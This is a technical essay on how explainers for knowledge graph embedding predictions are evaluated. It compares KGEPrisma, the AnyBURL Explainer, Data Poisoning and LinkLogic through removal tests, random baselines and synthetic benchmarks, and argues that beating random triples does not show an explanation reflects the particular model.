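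KGEPrisma also accepts clauses tied to the target at only one end, and these could have far more groundings. One example tied to the head is "the head acted in a film that belongs to some genre". For an actor with ten films of eight genres each, this clause would provide 10 + 80 = 90 triples. An example tied to the tail is "a film has its budget in the tail". If the tail is the dollar, this clause would cover every film in the graph with a budget in dollars.

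The published algorithm also doesn't exclude clauses that use the target's own relation. For example, the clause "some person has a net worth measured in the tail" would separate positive from negative pairs rather well, since that relation links the positive pairs by definition. Deleting all its groundings would remove every other fact that gives a person's net worth in dollars, leaving the model no examples from which to learn the answer. None of the explanations printed in the article are of this kind, but it prints only a handful out of many.

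Indirect evidence suggests that the number of triples deleted mattered. Betz and colleagues had tested the AnyBURL Explainer on the same graphs, deleting only one triple per target. The next table compares their MRRs with those from the KGEPrisma experiment, whose protocol called for deleting all grounding triples.

| Graph | Model | Nothing removed (one-triple test) | AnyBURL, one triple | Nothing removed (all-groundings test) | AnyBURL, all groundings |
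|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.775 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.244 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.175 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

On WN18RR, the damage was similar in the two experiments. A rule can have few groundings in that graph because the entities have few triples. On FB15k-237, where an entity has about nine times as many training triples, deleting all groundings lowered the MRR by 0.43 or 0.44 from the control, about ten times as much as deleting one triple. The controls on that graph are similar, so the targets in the later experiment were not simply more fragile. These results are what one would expect if much of the damage on FB15k-237 came from the number of deleted triples. They do not prove it, because the targets and settings differed in other ways and the later results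 vary a great deal between runs.

All the explainers with several triples may have gained from this, and KGEPrisma could have gained the most, since it has the widest choice of clauses. A list of the deleted triples would settle this. According to the article, Sony AI, which funded the research, is reviewing the code, and it will be released after publication. Until then, we can't tell how much of the 0.70 margin comes from choosing better triples and how much from deleting more of them. KGEPrisma's overall lead depends on this graph, so it is uncertain too.

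### What Kinship adds

Kinship offers the fairest comparison. The random path there has one triple, and Data Poisoning apparently also deletes one, so the two are matched in size. With TransE, the MRR was 0.80 after deleting the random triples and 0.05, which is chance level on this graph, after deleting those chosen by Data Poisoning. Each person appears in about 200 triples, so a random pick from the right neighbourhood would almost never be a particular one. The difference of 0.75 must therefore come mostly from Data Poisoning choosing better triples.

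In their examples, Wehner and colleagues found that TransE relies on inverse relations in Kinship, such as "term1" to predict "term2", and that Data Poisoning and Kelpie reliably pick out the inverse triple. KGEPrisma and the AnyBURL Explainer more often returned another sensible pattern and left MRRs between 0.51 and 0.60. The article describes those explanations as less faithful to the model but still a sensible justification of the link, which is the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. KGEPrisma searches the surroundings of the model's nearest neighbours, and the TransE result on Kinship shows that such a search can miss what the model depends on.

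On Kinship, deleting the explanations did limited damage to ConvE, whichever explainer produced them. MRR was 0.83 after local random deletion and between 0.65 and 0.75 after the explanations were deleted. Even after K-Lasso's deletions, which were the most damaging, half the targets still ranked first. Wehner and colleagues compared the explanations with those for the other models and found no reason for the difference. One possible cause is redundant evidence, since a graph with 200 triples per person gives a flexible model many ways to reach the same answer.

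Retraining DistMult on unchanged data lowered the MRR from 1 to 0.64 and Hits@1 to 0.55, so nearly half the targets lost first place. DistMult gives a triple and its reversal the same score, which makes it poorly suited to a graph of directed family ties, and many of its top ranks may have been partly luck. Local random deletion lowered the MRR to 0.53. Since chance level is 0.05, even a perfect explainer could beat local random by only about 0.48, and three of the six explainers reached that limit.

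Only two of the experiment's 81 pairs of MRR and Hits@1 break the limit MRR ≤ (1 + Hits@1)/2. One is the TransE control on Kinship. The other is local random deletion for DistMult on the same graph, with an MRR of 0.53 and a Hits@1 of 0.045. That Hits@1 is probably a misprint for 0.45, since every other value has two decimals and 0.45 would be plausible next to the 0.49 for global random deletion. There is no such obvious correction for the TransE control.

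## What beating a random baseline does not show

The AnyBURL Explainer beats random triples without using the embedding model. It uses only rules learned from the training graph, so it gives the same explanation for any two models that make the same prediction, even if they relied on different evidence. Yet in removal tests it does about as well as explainers that use the model's vectors and gradients. An explainer can therefore beat a random baseline by a wide margin without any information about the model it is supposed to explain.

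### One explainer without the model against seven with it

In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz and colleagues compared the AnyBURL Explainer with seven methods that need access to the model. Three compare the vectors of candidate triples with those of the target, three compare gradients of the training loss, and the seventh is Data Poisoning. Every method deleted one triple per target, chosen from those that shared an entity with the target. The table gives the MRR of 100 targets, averaged over five runs with the original filter set.

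| Graph | Model | Nothing removed | Random local | Data Poisoning | Best of the seven | AnyBURL Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.958 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.974 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.789 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
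| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

The AnyBURL Explainer comes within 0.007 of the best of the seven methods in every row and narrowly beats it in the last. The comparison favours the seven, because the best of them changes from row to row.

Methods with access to the model did not always choose good triples either. On WN18RR, Data Poisoning did less damage to ComplEx and DistMult than a random local triple. On the same graph, the method that picks the triple closest in direction to the target left DistMult with an MRR of 0.246, but it left ConvE with 0.981, which is less damage than random triples did (0.901).

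Betz and colleagues also tried to damage the predictions by adding false triples, which they made by replacing one entity in an explanation triple with a random one. The AnyBURL Explainer came first or second in 17 of the 24 comparisons, which covered both kinds of change, both metrics, three models and two graphs. Its best result was for ConvE on WN18RR, where its false triples lowered the MRR to 0.878, compared with 0.927 for the next best method. For ConvE on FB15k-237, however, adding random triples did slightly more damage (0.788) than adding the explainer's triples (0.799).

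### The reversed triple as an opponent

On WN18RR, five of the seven methods left ComplEx with an MRR between 0.272 and 0.296, and the AnyBURL Explainer left it with 0.278. These methods work very differently, so their similar results probably mean that they deleted mostly the same triples, the reversed copies that many targets on this graph have in the training data.

DistMult gives a triple and its reversal the same score, so training on a reversed copy of the target raises the target's score exactly as training on the target would. Deleting the copy therefore amounts to deleting the target from the training data.

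A simple rule can find these triples without an explainer. It would delete a training triple that leads from t back to h, or a random local triple if there is none. On WN18RR, this rule would probably come close to the best explainers, making it a much stronger baseline than random deletion. With DistMult, the AnyBURL Explainer beat random local deletion by 0.67. If the simple rule did equally well, that whole margin would show only that the explainer can look up a reversed triple.

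The rule applies less often on FB15k-237, whose makers removed most inverse relations. The AnyBURL Explainer is a better baseline there, since it applies many such rules and has no information about the model. Compared with it, none of the seven methods showed any benefit from access to the model. The largest advantage on either graph was 0.007, and retraining noise alone can shift an average over five runs by 0.01 or 0.02.

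A tie between a method that examines the model and one that ignores it does not prove that access to the model was useless. If a prediction depends on a reversed copy of the predicted triple, both methods will return that copy, provided the first examines the model correctly. A test can distinguish the methods only on targets for which the obvious triple is the wrong answer.

### Whether a model-blind explanation can be faithful

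These explanations can be called faithful on the grounds that faithfulness concerns only what the model's prediction depends on, not how the explainer found the triples. It would be odd to accept a triple as faithful when a gradient method returns it but reject the same triple when a rule-based method does. On WN18RR, removing the triples chosen by the AnyBURL Explainer moved more than 80% of ComplEx's and DistMult's targets out of first place.

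There is also reason to expect the method to work if, as Betz and colleagues assume, the vectors encode the graph's statistical regularities and rules can express them. They use only rules with one or two conditions because earlier work suggested that embedding models represent longer paths poorly. The explainer therefore uses some general knowledge of embedding models, but none of the particular model being explained. Other rule-based explainers have also done well. Sun and colleagues report that explanations from eXpath, which uses rules about paths, are about 20% better on two main metrics than those of the best existing method.

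The argument against model-blind explainers is that people usually want an explanation to learn something about the model. Suppose one model predicts people's nationality from their birthplace and another from their film credits. A model-blind explainer would return the birthplace for both, so a developer could never use it to discover that the second model relies on the wrong evidence. In the KGEPrisma experiment on Kinship, the triples chosen by the model-blind AnyBURL Explainer did far less damage to TransE than those chosen by Data Poisoning, which uses the model.

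The usual choice of targets, true triples that the model ranks first, hides this weakness. These are the predictions for which the model is most likely to have relied on a sound regularity in the graph. When the model confidently predicts something false, there may be no good rule that leads to the prediction, and the AnyBURL Explainer may return nothing.

The removal test also leaves part of the explainer's output unchecked. To explain the prediction that cheese contains carbohydrate, the explainer returned the triple that milk contains carbohydrate and a rule that cheese contains whatever milk contains (confidence 0.86). Deleting the milk triple can show that the prediction depends on it, but not that the model connects cheese with milk, because the deletion also changes the vector for carbohydrate.

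A single explanation can be faithful however it was produced, and the removal test gives evidence of whether it is. But an explainer's output is informative about a particular model only if the explainer would have returned a different explanation for a model that relied on other triples. Beating a random baseline, even a well-matched one, is not evidence that it would.

### Explaining two models that disagree

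One way to test whether an explainer reflects the particular model is to find a triple that model A ranks first and model B ranks far down, and run the explainer on that triple for each model. If it gives the same triples with the same importance for both, it has missed whatever made A predict the triple and B not. Such disagreements between models are easy to find, since even two training runs of the same model often give different top answers.

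A stricter version uses targets that both models rank first. The experimenter gets one set of explanations for A and another for B, deletes each set in turn, and retrains both models each time. With invented numbers, the drops in MRR might be:

| Deleted explanations | Drop for model A | Drop for model B |
|---|---|---|
| chosen for A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| chosen for B | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| random local triples | 0.10 | 0.10 |

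All four explanation results beat the random baseline, including the two where the explanations belong to the other model. The part that is specific to the model is the average advantage of the right explanations over the swapped ones:

((0.60 − 0.25) + (0.55 − 0.20))/2 = 0.35

This figure is 0, apart from noise, for a model-blind explainer, because it gives the same explanations for both models. It would also be 0 for a perfect explainer if both models relied on the same triples, so the test needs models that are likely to rely on different ones. TransE and DistMult are a reasonable pair, because only TransE can distinguish a triple from its reversal.

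Two runs of the same model with different seeds would not work for this test. Retraining replaces both with new runs of the same procedure, so the test could not show which explanation belonged to which run.

### Randomising the model's vectors

A quicker check requires no retraining. The experimenter replaces the trained vectors with random numbers, keeps the graph unchanged, and runs the explainer again on the same target. The random vectors contain no information from training, so an explanation that stays the same cannot have come from what the original model had learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and found that some popular attribution methods, including Guided Backprop, produced much the same image after the network's weights were randomised.

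The AnyBURL Explainer fails by design because it never uses the vectors, so its explanations can change only through chance in its own rule learning. KGEPrisma is a less obvious case because it does use the vectors, but only to pick nearby training triples, and it does the rest of its search in the graph. If most pairs linked by a relation have similar surroundings, choosing pairs at random could lead to the same clauses.

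The experimenter has to allow for some overlap by chance. Two random selections of k triples from n candidates share k²/n triples on average. With four triples out of 20, that is 0.8, so sharing three would be suspicious. If the head has only four training triples, as is common on WN18RR, an explainer that returns four triples about the head must return the same ones every time, so the check is useless.

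Passing the check proves little by itself. A method that added up the digits of the vectors and used the total to pick a triple would give completely different explanations after randomisation, and they would be worthless both times. The check becomes more informative in combination with a removal test. The experimenter runs the explainer on the randomised model, forces it to return as many triples as before, deletes those and retrains. Then

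contribution of the model = MRR after deleting the randomised explanations − MRR after deleting the real ones

The randomised explainer has the same candidates, filters and preferred shapes as the real one, so it is a matched baseline that doesn't require designing a sampler. For the AnyBURL Explainer, the contribution is zero however well it does against random triples.

### Synthetic graphs with known explanations

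Another approach is to build a graph for which the right explanation is known in advance. *FRUNI and FTREE Synthetic Knowledge Graphs for Evaluating Explainability* (Martin, Besold and Kumari, 2023) introduced two such graphs, one about relationships among university students and one about family trees. Hand-written rules generate some triples from others, so the correct explanation of a generated triple is the set of triples the rule used to produce it. Users can set the graph's size and the amount of noise.

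Martin and colleagues assessed four explainers on the graphs, which are meant to show whether explainers can handle predictions that rely on indirectly connected triples. The correct explanation may be a chain of three triples, like the one from Paris to Europe through Île-de-France and France. An explainer can find at most one of the three if it returns only triples about the head, and at most two if it returns triples about the head and the tail.

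A removal test might not reveal this, because deleting any one of the three breaks the chain. Unlike the drop in rank, a known answer shows whether an explanation is complete. It can also show that an explainer's search area is too small. Relatedly, Lonardi and colleagues note that a wider search can sometimes find a shorter explanation that is still effective.

The method's weakness is that the rule explains how the triple got into the graph, not necessarily how the model predicts it. If the graph records surnames, for instance, the model could have learned the shortcut that people with the same surname are related. An explainer that correctly identified this shortcut would then score worse than one that ignored the model and recovered the rule. The AnyBURL Explainer, which searches for short rules, should have an advantage on any graph generated from short rules. Barile and colleagues note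 that nobody rated the explanations in FRUNI and FTREE, and that their value is assumed based on the rules.

Experimenters can check whether a model relies on the supposedly correct triples by deleting them and retraining. If the model still makes the prediction, it was not relying on them alone. Even if it does rely on them, an explainer that succeeds on a synthetic graph may not succeed on a real one, where evidence is messier and one prediction can have several correct explanations. Halliwell, Gandon and Lecue raise this last problem in *A Simplified Benchmark for Ambiguous Explanations of Knowledge Graph Link Prediction*, because scoring against a single answer would penalise an explainer for finding another correct one. Kubo and Difallah observe that real graphs often lack known patterns, so it is unclear how well explainers work on them.

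GRainsaCK, the software library of Barile and colleagues, instead scores an explanation by whether it helps a language model predict the embedding model's answer to a query. The explanation scores 1 if adding it to the query turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. This measures how useful the explanation is to a reader. Sawashiro's birth in Tokyo would help the language model predict Japan whether or not the embedding model had used it, so this score does not separate the two kinds of explainer either.

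### Family ties in the LinkLogic benchmark

In *LinkLogic*, Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024) built an explainer of the same name and a benchmark from real data. The explainer uses the trained model. It adds random noise to the head and tail vectors 1,000 times and records how the target's score changes. It then fits a regression that predicts these changes from the scores of nearby paths, and returns the paths with positive weights.

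The benchmark covers 6,260 triples that name someone's parent, taken from FB13, a Freebase extract with 13 relations, and an extended version with siblings. For each triple it lists paths that common sense would accept as a reason. The reasons for Leopold Mozart being Maria Mozart's parent include:

| Path | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Leopold has a child, Maria | 1 |
| Maria has a sibling, Wolfgang, whose parent is Leopold | 1 |
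| Leopold has a child, Wolfgang | 1 |
| Maria has a parent, Anna, whose spouse is Leopold | 0.5 |

A confidence of 1 is supposed to mean that the path guarantees the target, but in the third row it doesn't, since Leopold could have a son without being Maria's father. Kumar-Singh and colleagues also count single steps of a good path as good reasons.

LinkLogic was also compared with a non-random baseline that ranks paths by the plausibility scores the embedding model gives them. LinkLogic's top-ranked path scored about 40% better against the benchmark, and the difference was smaller for lower-ranked paths. In a test on 895 targets, the available paths also included the reversed triple, such as the one that names Maria as Leopold's child. LinkLogic ranked it first 95% of the time.

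This is a sensible check, but it does not show that the prediction depended on training on the reversed triple. That triple's score uses the same two noisy vectors as the target's score, so if the model has learned that "child" reverses "parent", the two scores will rise and fall together even if the reversed triple was never in the training data.

The regression also fit the model only modestly. For true triples from all 13 relations, it explained on average 29% of the variation in the model's scores, with better results for family relations. For false triples it explained 1 or 2%, and LinkLogic usually returned no path. Kumar-Singh and colleagues say they tested only one type of model (ComplEx), one dataset and one task. Most family links appear in the graph in both directions, so the study mainly concerns facts that the model had already seen in some form.

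LinkLogic may use triples that are not in the graph if the model scores them as plausible, so it can reveal model errors that a model-blind explainer must miss. For example, to explain who Anne Frank's mother was, it used the false triple that Anne was married to her sister, Margot Frank. The original graph has no sibling relation, and Kumar-Singh and colleagues suspect that the model used "spouse" instead because both relations hold in both directions. They found this kind of error in ten explanations. After they retrained the model with a sibling relation, it correctly assigned six of the ten pairs to that relation.

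The AnyBURL Explainer could not have returned the false marriage, because it draws its explanations from the training triples. A removal test could not have checked the marriage either, because there is no such triple to delete.

### Good explainers that fail to beat random triples

A comparison with random triples can also make a good explainer look bad. If a prediction has redundant support, deleting one correct triple does not change it. Betz and colleagues ran the explainer repeatedly on FB15k-237, keeping out the triples they had already deleted, and in many cases found several strong pieces of evidence for the same target. If a prediction fails only after the third round, the first two explanations may have been right. The experimenter would still have to compare this result with the effect of deleting the same total number of random triples, because three rounds remove more data than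 one.

A feature that helps readers can count against an explainer when explanations are tested by deleting triples. As the number of siblings grew, LinkLogic kept returning about the same number of paths, while the simpler ranking returned more and more. A reader gains little from seeing five siblings listed as five reasons. But if an experimenter deletes the triples about one sibling, the other four still support the prediction, so the explanation seems to have failed.

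Memorised facts cause the same result for another reason, as do self-loops like those TransE predicted on FB15k-237. Deleting a few other triples may have no effect on either.

Comparing several explainers on the same targets helps to tell whether an explainer has failed or the targets have no short explanation. If every explainer fails, the targets may have no short explanation, but if one succeeds, the others missed an explanation that exists. Data Poisoning's poor results for DistMult on WN18RR are a real failure, since other explainers found triples whose removal moved most of the targets out of first place.

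A method can also lose to a random baseline because of a bug in its implementation. In the experiment of Bhardwaj and colleagues, Gradient Rollback did less damage on WN18RR than random local triples. Betz and colleagues left Gradient Rollback out of their comparison because its developers had pointed to possible mistakes in the implementation used there. The loss may therefore be due to a programming error rather than the method itself.
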